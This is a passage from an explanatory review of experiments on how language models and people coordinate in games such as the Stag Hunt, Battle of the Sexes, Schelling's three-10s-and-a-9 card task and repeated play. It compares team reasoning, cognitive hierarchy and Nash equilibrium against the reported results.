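Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in coordination, Stag Hunt, Chicken and anti-coordination (where players gain by choosing different actions). It scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game.

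GPT-5.6 Luna's Stag Hunt result is good evidence that the model reaches the better equilibrium with a copy of itself, although the result averages over tables of many sizes. The coordination result is harder to interpret because Sinishaw and colleagues describe that game only as one where both players gain by choosing the same action. A score near 1 would show that the model finds the best match if one match had a higher payoff than the others, but only that the copies choose the same action if all matches had equal payoffs.

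The open-weight models varied more. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the Stag Hunt. To score in that range with the example payoffs, two copies would each have to choose Stag 87% to 96% of the time. Larger open-weight models did not consistently beat smaller ones. On two-by-two tables, the open-weight models' average scores across all kinds of game ranged from 0.08 to 0.37, compared with 0.50 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.89 for Gemini.

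Several open-weight models did very badly when copies had to do different things. Three of them, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination, and some had sharply negative scores in Battle of the Sexes. A match scored 1 and a miss scored −1, so if every answer was a definite choice, Gemma 4 e4B's score of −0.88 means that its copies matched about 6% of the time. Random choices would have matched half the time. On the same assumption, GPT-5.6 Luna's copies matched between 74% and 80% of the time.

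Superrational reasoning predicts this failure for players who see the game only from their own side. Sinishaw and colleagues similarly attribute it to the copies having no player number or outside signal to break the tie. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, which two copies following the same randomised rule could not do. Something in the prompt must have distinguished the copies, perhaps their positions as player 1 and player 2 or differences in their payoffs. Gemma's copies apparently had the same information and didn't use it.

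### Realistic stories instead of payoff tables

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *GT-HARMBENCH* on games presented as stories about AI risk. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 picked out the risks that involve several parties, matched them to types of game and wrote a story for each. In one Coordination story, two hospitals must each choose between two technical standards, and both lose funding if they choose differently. GPT-5.1 also filtered the stories for realism and correct structure, which left 1,535, including 317 Stag Hunts, 180 Coordination games and 141 Battles of the Sexes.

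Each story has two versions, one from each player's point of view. A model read each version separately and recommended an action, and the researchers combined the two answers. The other player in the story might be a rival company or a foreign government. The prompts did not disclose that a copy of the same model would answer for that player.

The main measure is the share of stories in which the two answers together give the highest total payoff. What counts as success depends on the game:

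| Game | Outcomes that count as success | Two random players | Average of 15 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Either match | 50% | 80% | 50% and 92% |
| Stag Hunt | Joint Stag only | 25% | 57% | 20% and 85% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Either match | 50% | 47% | 23% and 68% |

The average is higher for Coordination than for the Stag Hunt, but the Stag Hunt average is a larger multiple of chance. The two matches in the Coordination stories pay the same, so the 80% average measures how often copies match, not whether they find a better equilibrium. The Battle of the Sexes result also measures only matching, because the Stag Hunt is the only one of these three games with a payoff-dominant equilibrium.

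The models weren't mixing in Battle of the Sexes, although their average is very close to the 48% that the mixed equilibrium gives in the example game. The average is near one half because copies reliably match in some stories and fail to match in others. When the researchers gave 13 of the models a sample of stories from all the games, repeating each story five times, an average of 92% of the outcomes were the same as the most common outcome for that story.

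### How often the copies hunt stag

Cobben and colleagues also report how often each pair reached a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In the Stag Hunt, these equilibria are joint Stag and joint Hare, so subtracting the share of joint Stag from this rate gives the share of joint Hare. The last column below covers mismatches and a small number of refusals and unreadable answers.

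| Model | Joint Stag | Joint Hare | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 2% | 13% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 42% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| Average of all 15 | 57% | 19% | 24% |

When copies reached an equilibrium, it was the better one three-quarters of the time, but the rate varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash almost never settled on joint Hare, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about half the stories. Capability doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3 8B, one of the smallest models, ties for the highest share of joint Stag.

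Nash equilibrium allows both Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare, so it can't explain why one model prefers Stag and another prefers Hare. It also rules out mismatches, which were DeepSeek V3.2's most common result. Mismatches between copies of one model are surprising because the payoffs are nearly always the same from both sides. The most likely cause is the wording of the two versions of each story, which neither Nash equilibrium nor team reasoning takes into account.

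We can't tell from these Stag Hunts whether models will choose Stag when it is the riskier choice. The payoffs differ from story to story, and the rules for generating them fix only their order: joint Stag pays most, then joint Hare, then Hare alone, then Stag alone. Payoffs of 9, 5, 3 and 0 fit those rules. Against a partner who tosses a coin, Stag would average 4.5 and Hare 4, so joint Stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. A model could choose Stag in such a story even if it thought its partner was only as likely as not to do the same. To separate this motive from greater reliance on the partner, we would need the results broken down by how likely the partner must be to choose Stag before Stag is worth choosing.

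Because no answer depended on who the partner was, the researchers could also pair answers from different models. Compared with pairs of copies, these mixed pairs succeeded less often in the Stag Hunt (by about 7 percentage points) and Coordination (by 8), but more often in Battle of the Sexes (by 6). In that game, two copies tend to choose the options that favour themselves in the same stories, while a different model is more likely to choose the option that favours its partner.

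### Adding numbers and changing the order

The main test described the consequences to the models in words. Cobben and colleagues then added the numerical payoffs to the stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, this reduced the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 10.6 percentage points on average and increased the share of Nash equilibria by 7.7 points. In Coordination, where the outcomes with the highest total payoff are also Nash equilibria, the numbers seem to have helped slightly. Eleven models matched 85% of the time with the numbers and 80% without them.

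Putting the options in random order reduced that 85% to about 75%. GPT-5.1 lost only 3 points, but Qwen3 30B lost 21. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, so almost all its apparent coordination came from the order of the options. On average, the other models still matched much more often than chance, which suggests that they also used the names of the options or details of the story. Order is a reasonable focal point if both players see the same list, but it fails if their lists differ, and neither player can tell when that has happened.

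Removing the stories had a much larger effect. Cobben and colleagues gave 14 models only the payoff table, with the actions labelled A and B:

| Game | With story | Table only |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 79% | 97% |
| Stag Hunt | 59% | 48% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 46% | 23% |

In Coordination, copies probably matched by choosing A, since only the labels distinguished the options. In Battle of the Sexes, the table makes each player's favourite obvious, and copies that both choose their favourite never match. Claude 4.5 Opus matched 68% of the time with stories, the best result, but only 11% of the time with the table.

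The Stag Hunt average is misleading because three models account for the whole fall: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. The other 11 hunted stag slightly more often with the table than with the story. Claude 4.5 Opus rose from 70% to 90% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 72% to 92%, while GPT-5.2 reached only 40%. So only some models reliably find the payoff-dominant equilibrium when they see only numbers.

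Llama 3.2 3B's results show that a matching score can mislead. Given only the table, its copies matched in all the Coordination games and 94% of the Battles of the Sexes, by far the best result in that game. They also reached joint Hare in nearly every Stag Hunt and failed every control game, where one action is best whatever the partner does. A model would produce this pattern if it always chose action B and ignored the payoffs. Two copies of such a model would also match in Hi-Lo, but whether they reached Hi or Lo would depend on which action the experimenter had labelled B.

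### The missing Hi-Lo experiment

No published study seems to have given recent language models a bare Hi-Lo table in a single round and reported how often they choose Hi. Affonso, for example, used 38 games, including a Stag Hunt and a Battle of the Sexes, but no Hi-Lo. Researchers may have thought the answer too obvious to check. The test would still be worth running, because the theories of Nash equilibrium and team reasoning differ most clearly in Hi-Lo, and a low rate of Hi would count against both payoff dominance and risk dominance.

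The control games suggest that the rate would be high. With stories, the 15 models chose the best action for both players almost every time, and with the table alone, 13 of 14 did so in at least 96% of games. These models can identify and choose the highest payoff when the partner's choice doesn't matter. It does matter in Hi-Lo, but a player risks no more by choosing Hi than by choosing Lo.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest substitute. In its Semantic Selection game, two players have to choose the same lever. One lever has a payoff of 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow on it. A model wrote a program that played both roles, and the researchers then paired roles from separately written programs. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only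 model that reliably chose the best joint plan in this game and a similar one. The other models switched between the two approaches, so their programs often failed to match.

This is a weak test of whether models prefer a better equilibrium, because the better one pays only slightly more. If the marked lever pays 1, the 1.01 lever is worth choosing whenever the partner is at least 49.8% likely to choose it. A player who expects the arrow to draw the partner to the marked lever should therefore choose that lever too. In the example Hi-Lo game, Hi pays twice as much as Lo, so Hi is worth choosing even if the partner is only about 33% likely to choose it.

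Hayler and colleagues' results for a small card game are more troubling because the difference in payoff was larger. One player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C, and the other sees that action before replying. Only one code, playing A with card 2 and C with card 1, earns the full 10 points every time. Programs written separately by the same model averaged 7.40. In an altered version where the reverse code, A with card 1 and C with card 2, also earns 10, the average was 9.53.

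A team reasoner should find the original version at least as easy as the altered one, since only one joint plan is best. But the models did better in the altered version, where two plans tied for best. This seems to be because A goes naturally with 1 and C with 2, as the letters and numbers are then both in order. In the altered version this obvious code is one of the two best, so the models agree on it. In the original a different code is better, and some models adopt that one while others adopt the obvious one. Language models may therefore choose Hi less reliably if the experimenter gives Lo a more attractive label. An experiment on Hi-Lo could easily test this.

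### Does it matter that the model knows?

In the two main studies, Sinishaw and colleagues always told the models that they faced a copy, and Cobben and colleagues never did. The studies also used different models, payoffs and prompts, so comparing them can't show whether this information changes the models' choices. To isolate its effect, researchers have to give the same model the same game with and without the information.

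Hayler and colleagues used a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal and the pair ends up with 5. She can instead signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, but they haven't agreed what the signal means. Either player can also end the game, in which case the pair earns a point or less.

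The choice resembles a Stag Hunt, with a safe option worth 5 and a risky one worth up to 10. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability *p*, the light is worth 20*p* − 10 on average, so it beats removing the wall only when *p* is above 75%.

GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when it knew nothing special about its partner, but only about 5% of the time when told that it was playing with an identical instance of itself. Copies can earn 10 points instead of 5 by leaving the wall up if they share an idea of what the light should mean. But GPT-5.2 turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Bob could only guess, for an average of 0, or end the game for half a point. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall more than 95% of the time before being told they were playing with copies, but afterward did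 so only about half the time when the animal was a dog.

So the information made the models more confident in their partner but no easier to predict, and superrational reasoning requires both confidence and predictability. A player who expects a copy to follow the same rule still has to choose a rule that works when both follow it, and "always turn the light on" does not. Greater confidence might help in a Stag Hunt, because "choose Stag" works when both players follow it.

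Small changes in wording also affect play in Cat & Dog. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were a red and a blue light instead of on and off. Newer models play very differently from one another even when no message mentions a copy. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting and removed it 74% of the time at its highest, while GPT-5.6 Sol never removed it more than 11% of the time. The effect of telling a model about its copy may therefore vary just as much between models.

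*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) found that telling a model it is playing against itself can raise or lower its contributions, depending on the rest of the prompt. Models played a repeated public goods game and were told that their opponent was either "another AI agent" or themselves. In the two-player versions, this changed contributions in five or six of nine combinations of prompts. In one version, most models contributed less to their supposed copy when the prompt emphasised the collective good, and more when it told them to be selfish. The actual opponent in that version was a different model, so the message alone caused the change. The differences were at most four points, and they may not apply to a single round because the game was repeated.

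The most direct evidence about the Stag Hunt comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar their partner was to them. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, all but the oldest model normally defected almost every time, but some switched to cooperation when the score was high enough. In the Stag Hunt, the score mattered mostly when it was low.

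That is roughly what the earlier calculation for superrational players suggests. Stag becomes the better choice once the chance of identical reasoning exceeds 20%, so raising that chance from 50% to 100% doesn't change which choice is better. If models treat the similarity score roughly like this chance, telling them that their partner is an exact copy should matter only to those that would otherwise expect a very different partner.

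## Tasks that separate the theories, given to people and to language models

Most of the theories predict Hi in Hi-Lo, so researchers need another task to tell them apart. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested one in 1960, and Thom and colleagues explain it with cards.

### Three 10s and a 9

Two players see the same four cards, three worth 10 and one worth 9. If they choose the same card, each gets its value, and otherwise they get nothing. The three 10s are different cards, with different patterns on their backs, but the players can't see the patterns. The cards also lie in a different random order for each player, so position doesn't help them choose the same 10. The 9 is therefore the only card that both players can identify.

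This leaves two sensible rules, which earn the following on average:

| Rule | Partner picks any card at random | Both players follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a 10 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Pick the 9 | 2.25 | 9.00 |

A step-1 player in the cognitive hierarchy expects their partner to choose at random, so only the first column matters and a 10 is better. Players who reason for more steps expect their partners to choose a 10 even more often, so they pick one too. A team reasoner compares the joint plans in the second column. The 9 is the better plan because two players who both choose a 10 pick the same one only a third of the time.

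Picking the 9 still does not prove team reasoning. A superrational player, who also assumes that both players follow the same rule, would pick it too. So would anyone who thinks the partner is at least 27% likely to pick the 9 and will otherwise pick a 10. Cognitive hierarchy's prediction also depends on what "at random" means. If step-0 players toss a coin between "a 10" and "the 9", instead of choosing among the four cards, the 9 earns a step-1 player 4.5 on average and a 10 earns 1.67.

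Picking a 10 doesn't rule out team reasoning either. Suppose that players who don't identify with the pair always pick a 10. In Bacharach's theory of unreliable team reasoning, picking the 9 is then the better plan only if more than 54% of players identify with the pair.

### How people choose

Thom and colleagues ran the task with six cards at a time, first online with 632 students and then in a laboratory with 220 people. Players got no feedback between choices. One set of cards, worth 10, 10, 10, 9, 8 and 8, is very close to Schelling's. Online, 47% of players picked a 10 and 41% picked the 9. In the laboratory, 52% picked a 10 and 39% picked the 9.

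People therefore split, and the larger group chose a 10, which was the worse choice. Against the laboratory players, a 10 would have earned 1.7 on average and the 9 would have earned 3.5. A player who knew how others behave would have picked the 9 without any team reasoning.

A player might also pick the 9 just because it is the odd one out, so some sets test for this. With five 10s and a 1, two players who both pick a 10 average 2, so a team reasoner should ignore the odd card. With 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 1, picking a 9 is best because it averages 4.5, while a 10 averages 3.33 and the odd card yields 1.

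In the laboratory, everyone came with a friend and then played either with that friend or with a stranger. Afterwards, the researchers used a statistical method to sort players by their pattern of choices:

| Players | Team reasoning | Pick the highest | Pick the lowest or the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, online | 40.4% | 44.5% | 15.1% |
| Strangers, laboratory | 46.4% | 40.0% | 13.6% |
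| Friends, laboratory | 20.6% | 58.8% | 20.6% |

This is a problem for the theory because friends felt much closer to their partners than strangers did, and if closeness makes people think as a team, friends should have used team reasoning more. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends tried to predict each other's choices instead, but there was no sign that their predictions were accurate. Friends matched on 4.6 of the 20 sets and strangers on 5.2, compared with the 3.3 expected from picking at random.

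The gap between 46.4% and 20.6% is weak evidence because the researchers chose the sorting after seeing the results, and a simpler count shows no real difference. Friends made an average of 10.0 choices that fitted team reasoning, and strangers made 9.6. Thom and colleagues concede that a cognitive hierarchy might produce all three patterns if people have different ideas of what a step-0 player does, although that would not explain why strangers who felt closer to their partners made more team-reasoning choices.

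The card task can't separate team reasoning from Nash equilibrium, because matching on any card is an equilibrium. Colman and colleagues separated them with games that have only one equilibrium and another outcome that is better for both players. A team reasoner should aim for the better outcome even though it isn't an equilibrium. In the first experiment, 81 people chose among five options in lifelike stories. Two of the stories were meant to encourage collective thinking and two individual thinking. The second experiment used abstract games with three options. Players in both experiments were paid real money, and in games with this structure most chose the team-reasoning option over the equilibrium one.

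That is good evidence against the view that people always play the equilibrium of the game as printed. It is weaker evidence for team reasoning, because kindness can have the same effect. Colman and colleagues show this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 to a lone defector whose partner gets 1. For a player who gives 60% weight to their own payoff and 40% to their partner's, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2.8 if the partner cooperates, and 2.2 and 2 if the partner defects. This player cooperates either way, without thinking as a team. The cards, like Hi-Lo, avoid the problem because both players always get the same amount.

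### Picking, guessing and coordinating

In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy in two experiments. The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham one supported cognitive hierarchy.

Many of their questions offered a short list of options, such as Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People answered under one of three instructions. Those told to "pick" could choose any option and had no partner to match. Those told to "guess" had to guess what another person chose. Those told to "coordinate" had a partner, and both tried to choose the same option and were paid only if they did.

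The theories predict different relationships between these answers. In cognitive hierarchy theory, people coordinate by working out what their partner is inclined to choose, so their answers when coordinating should be similar to their guesses. Team reasoners look for a rule that would lead both players to the same option, which may be one that few people would pick or guess.

To measure agreement, the researchers used the *coordination index*, the probability that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

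coordination index = sum over options of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose 50 people choose among five options, with 30 choosing one and five choosing each of the others. The index is (30 × 29 + 4 × 5 × 4) ÷ (50 × 49), or 0.39. Multiplying by the number of options gives the normalised index, here 1.94. The normalised index is about 1 if people choose at random, and with five options it is 5 if everyone chooses the same one.

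Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put 14 of the text questions from each city to more than 20 language models. Their average normalised scores for people and for two families of models are:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam questions** | | | |
| People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
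| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham questions** | | | |
| People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The human rows fit the split that Bardsley and colleagues found. In Amsterdam, people agreed far more when coordinating than when guessing, so they must have been doing something other than guessing when they coordinated. In Nottingham, the two scores were close. For example, on the question about Colorado and the other places, people scored 2.77 when guessing and 2.88 when coordinating. They chose Florida most often in both tasks and didn't switch to Ontario, the only option outside the United States, when coordinating.

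### What the models did with these questions

Both model families beat people on the Amsterdam questions under every instruction, but the models did less well on the Nottingham questions. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people were clearly better at guessing and coordinating on those questions, although the Llama models alone did slightly better than people.

But the models' scores were already high when they were only asked to pick. Asking people to coordinate raised their score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The same instruction raised the Llama scores by 0.22 and 0.29, and the Qwen scores by 0.15 both times. The models therefore agree mostly because they give similar answers to similar prompts, whether or not they have a partner to match.

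A clear example is a Nottingham question whose options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. When people tried to coordinate, most chose money, and their score of 4.33 means that two of them would match 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when they weren't asked to coordinate.

Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, which was clever but unhelpful. People mostly preferred 2000 when guessing. For the question with Ontario and the American states, the models tended to choose the first option, which does not help when the order is random. GPT-4o had similarly relied on order in the stories about AI risk.

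Aharon and colleagues ran two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Higher settings did not reliably raise scores, and some scores fell. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option in the list anyway. This is a problem for any account in which models coordinate by reasoning about their partners, since more reasoning should improve their coordination. It may be less of a problem for current models, as most of these results come from much older ones.

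Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When the researchers told models that they were in Nottingham, or paired with someone from there, the coordination score rose from 2.50 to 2.66 for the Llama models and from 2.14 to 2.31 for the Qwen models. But the score for picking rose more, from 2.21 to 2.48 for Llama and from 1.99 to 2.47 for Qwen, so the prompt seems mainly to have made answers more uniform.

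Agreement among models also doesn't carry over to people. Aharon and colleagues compared a mix of answers from people and gpt-oss-120B with answers from people alone. People and the model had different focal points, and under the instruction to coordinate, the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones.

We can't tell from this whether a model would pick the 9. Aharon and colleagues list a score beside each option in the prompt, but every option in their example is worth 10, and they don't report separate results for options with unequal scores. We couldn't tell from the coordination index either, because it ignores payoffs. In Hi-Lo, a group that always chose Lo would have the same perfect index as one that always chose Hi.

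Schelling's task should be easy to run on language models, except that a model has to name the card it wants, and any name can become a focal point. Hayler and colleagues avoided this problem in a game with five equal levers by secretly shuffling the lever numbers for each player, so that one player's lever 3 might be the other's lever 5. The same method would work for three 10s and a 9.

### Agreeing on who gets what

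Aharon and colleagues also tested the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests conflict. Each player has a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Both players privately assign every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Each disc is a small Battle of the Sexes, but giving each one to the nearer player is a natural way to agree.

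Over ten boards, pairs of people earned a combined total of about 51 points. Pairing people's recorded choices with gpt-oss-120B raised this to about 61. If both players had claimed every disc, they would have lost a combined total of about 42 points. gpt-oss-120B usually behaved much like a program that gives each disc to the nearer player, even when the prompt did not ask it to cooperate. The smaller gpt-oss-20B did worse, with a combined total of about 47, and extra reasoning again made little difference.

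The models did better here than in the bare Battle of the Sexes table, probably because distance gives both players the same rule for dividing the gains.

### The same problem with levers

The lever game that Hu and colleagues used to study learning agents is Schelling's task with different numbers. The nine levers with a reward of 1 correspond to the 10s, and the one with a reward of 0.9 corresponds to the 9.

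Ordinary self-play training leads to one of the nine other levers, because agents who train together get a higher reward from it than from the 0.9 lever. They don't learn in training that another pair would probably settle on a different one of the nine.

Hu and colleagues proposed *other-play*, which changes what the agents are trained to maximise. In self-play, a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ gets the score J(π₁, π₂), its average payoff. In other-play, the score is

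average over relabellings φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

A relabelling swaps things that are equivalent in the game, here the nine levers that pay 1. It works like this:

1. Suppose both agents have learned to pull lever 3. Before each round, the training program shuffles the nine equal levers for one of them, so that "lever 3" now means any of the nine. The agents match one time in nine and average 0.11.
2. Suppose both have learned to pull the 0.9 lever. There is no other lever like it, so the shuffle leaves it alone. The agents always match and get 0.9.
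3. Training towards the higher score therefore leads to the 0.9 lever.

If training finds the best strategy, every separately trained pair should reach the same answer, so agents from different pairs should also get 0.9 when they play together.

| Strategy | Score in self-play | Score in other-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both pull one particular lever that pays 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Both pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

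The scores in the last column are the ones a team reasoner would calculate for the two plans. The agents don't need to reason this way, because the training program compares the plans for them. The program also needs a list of which levers are equivalent. Hu and colleagues assume that someone supplies this list in advance, which is easy for ten levers and much harder for a complicated game.

Later methods try to do without the list. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) has the program learn which strategies are equivalent, including some that differ by more than labels. The paper tests this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Trained agents averaged 23.6 out of 25 points when playing with relabelled versions of themselves.

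In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a sequence of agents at the same time, each learning to play well with the one below it. This is close to a cognitive hierarchy. Their results in Hanabi were competitive with other methods, including when the partner was a program built to play like a person. But the method should fail in the lever game if the lowest agent pulls levers at random, because the next agent would then earn on average 0.1 from a lever that pays 1 and only 0.09 from the odd one. So a method can work well in a complex game like Hanabi and still get Schelling's problem wrong.

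### Telling language models to avoid arbitrary choices

Hayler and colleagues turned the idea behind other-play into a short instruction for language models, telling them to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good one. They tried it on Cat & Dog, the game in which Alice can signal with a light or pay to remove a wall.

Cat & Dog has much the same structure as the cards. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" would each earn 10 if both players used the same one, like two of Schelling's 10s. Strangers who each choose one at random average 0. Removing the wall earns 5 and, like the 9, has no equivalent alternative.

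With the added text, Grok 4.1 Fast's average rose from −0.75 to exactly 5, and GPT-5.2's rose from 4.5 to exactly 5. In the game with one lever worth 1.01 and another marked with a red arrow, the same text led models that wrote programs to choose the 1.01 lever consistently, even though the text gave no rule for choosing between the two.

The instruction can also make models too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat & Dog, players have time to work out what a signal means. Without the instruction, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both took the safe 5 points in every round and ended with 50.

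Removing the wall is also an easier choice than picking the 9, because Bob only has to name the animal he sees and doesn't need to have thought of the same plan. A player who picks the 9 gets nothing unless the partner independently picks it too. A cautious individual might therefore remove the wall and still pick a 10, so we can't infer from the models' success in Cat & Dog which card they would choose.

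### Models from different developers

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an experiment published as a blog post, tested whether models from different companies share focal points. The author gave 75 short prompts, such as "An island", to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The author told each model that it was playing with other AI models and would earn a point for each one that gave exactly the same answer.

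The best possible score was four points per prompt. GPT-5 came first with 1.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro last with 1.64. Any given pair of models gave the same answer about 43% of the time, which is far above chance when almost any word is allowed. All five models chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "A minor lake" with "pond". Grok 4 sometimes differed from the rest. When asked for an animal, it said "llama" while the others said "dog" or "cat", and when asked for an AI model, it said "Grok".

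The models were trying to match. Claude's written reasoning on one prompt described looking for a "Schelling point", another name for a focal point, though the instructions never used the term. But we can't tell how much trying to match changed the answers, because the author did not run the same prompts without asking for a match. Models trained on similar text may say "7" and "Paris" anyway. The Llama models in Aharon and colleagues' study agreed almost as much when picking as when coordinating, so much of the 43% might remain if nobody mentioned a partner.

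## Repeated games between language models

Two copies of a model that meet once in Battle of the Sexes cannot find out which of them will give way. If they play ten rounds and see each result, they can use earlier results to settle on one equilibrium or alternate between the two. Repetition can also help a pair leave the worse equilibrium in Hi-Lo or the Stag Hunt.

### What repetition adds

Suppose Ann and Bob take turns in the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7, both choosing A in odd rounds and B in even ones, and so average 8.5 each. This is an equilibrium of the repeated game. If Ann departs from the schedule in any round, she gets 0 instead of 7 or 10, and she gains nothing later if Bob keeps to the schedule regardless. Alternation needs no threat of punishment, because each round's outcome is already an equilibrium of that round. Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma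 does depend on such a threat, and it can unravel when the players know which round is the last.

The repeated game has many other equilibria, including always choosing A and always choosing B. An equilibrium can even include a deliberately wasted round. Suppose the plan for ten rounds is that both players insist on their own favourite in round 1, get nothing, and then alternate, starting with A. If one player gives way in round 1, both will choose the other player's favourite for the rest of the game. Neither player gains by giving way, because Ann would get 70 points instead of 78, and Bob would get 70 instead of 75.

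Nash equilibrium therefore rules out rather few patterns of repeated play, mainly those in which a player keeps passing up points for no later benefit. Team reasoning rules out more, because the best joint plan can't include a round in which the players fail to match when they could have. Team reasoning recommends alternating only if the team cares how the points are shared, as it does under Karpus and Radzvilas's measure of mutual advantage.

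| Pattern in Battle of the Sexes | Average payoffs | Equilibrium of the repeated game? | Fits team reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 8.5 and 8.5 | Yes | Yes |
| The same match every round | 10 and 7 | Yes | Only if the team counts just the total |
| One player always insists, the other takes turns | 5 and 3.5 | No | No |
| Both always insist | 0 and 0 | No | No |

Identical players can also use the history of play to coordinate, which they can't do reliably in a single round. Two copies can toss coins until they happen to match, and then take turns. They waste one round on average, so over ten rounds each scores about 7.65 points a round. This is almost an equilibrium, since a player who insists instead of tossing a coin gains only about half a point over the whole game. Coordinating is harder for copies that don't randomise. If both insist in round 1, they see mirror-image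 histories and may both give way in round 2.

In a repeated Stag Hunt, even a selfish player can have a reason to choose Stag first. Suppose Ann and Bob have both been choosing Hare, and Bob copies whatever Ann did last. If Ann switches to Stag and keeps choosing it, she gets 0 instead of 2 in that round and 4 instead of 2 in every later one. She gains overall if at least two more rounds follow. Joint Stag late in a repeated game is therefore weaker evidence of team reasoning than joint Stag in a single round.

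### GPT-4 and the partner who took turns

The usual starting point is the study by Akata and colleagues, which was published in 2025 but tested models from 2023 and earlier. Five models played one another for ten rounds: GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. In Battle of the Sexes, they also played against simple programs. Two of these each chose one option every round, and a third alternated, starting with the option its partner preferred.

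Against a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 always chose the one that could give it more points. Their choices matched in half the rounds, and GPT-4 averaged 5 points per round, when following the program's alternation would have given it 8.5. This fits neither Nash equilibrium nor team reasoning. GPT-4 gave up 7 points in every second round, and repeating its choice could not have raised its score later because the program alternated whatever GPT-4 did.

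GPT-4 still didn't alternate when Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the units of payment and the story around the game. When they gradually shifted the payoffs from favouring one option to favouring the other, GPT-4 switched to the newly favoured option and chose it every time.

GPT-4 could predict the program's moves but didn't use this when choosing its own. To test whether it had noticed the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, and its predictions were right from round 5 onwards. When it only watched a game between two other players, it predicted the pattern correctly from round 3.

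The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before making its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5, and its matching rate as player 1 rose from 50% to 80%. When it played as player 2 against the same program, however, its matching rate fell from 50% to 30%.

Predicting its partner's move before choosing also made GPT-4 quicker to give way. As player 1 against a program that always chose player 2's favourite, it matched in 90% of rounds, up from 60%. Two copies that both predicted first matched in every round, always on player 1's favourite, so player 1 averaged 10 and player 2 averaged 7. We would expect this from players who work out what the partner will do and choose the best reply. Such a player takes turns with a partner who takes turns and gives in to one who insists. Its behaviour fits Nash equilibrium well, but it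 does not consider which joint plan is best for the pair.

The perfect score for the two copies may also be partly due to the prompt, which listed the same option first for both players. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 chose that option in every round, whichever side they were on, so they matched each other and copies of themselves 100% of the time without adjusting to the other player. By matching rate alone, these two weak models coordinated better than two unprompted copies of GPT-4, which matched in 60% of rounds. Two copies of the alternating program never matched, because each began with the other's favourite and both then switched every round.

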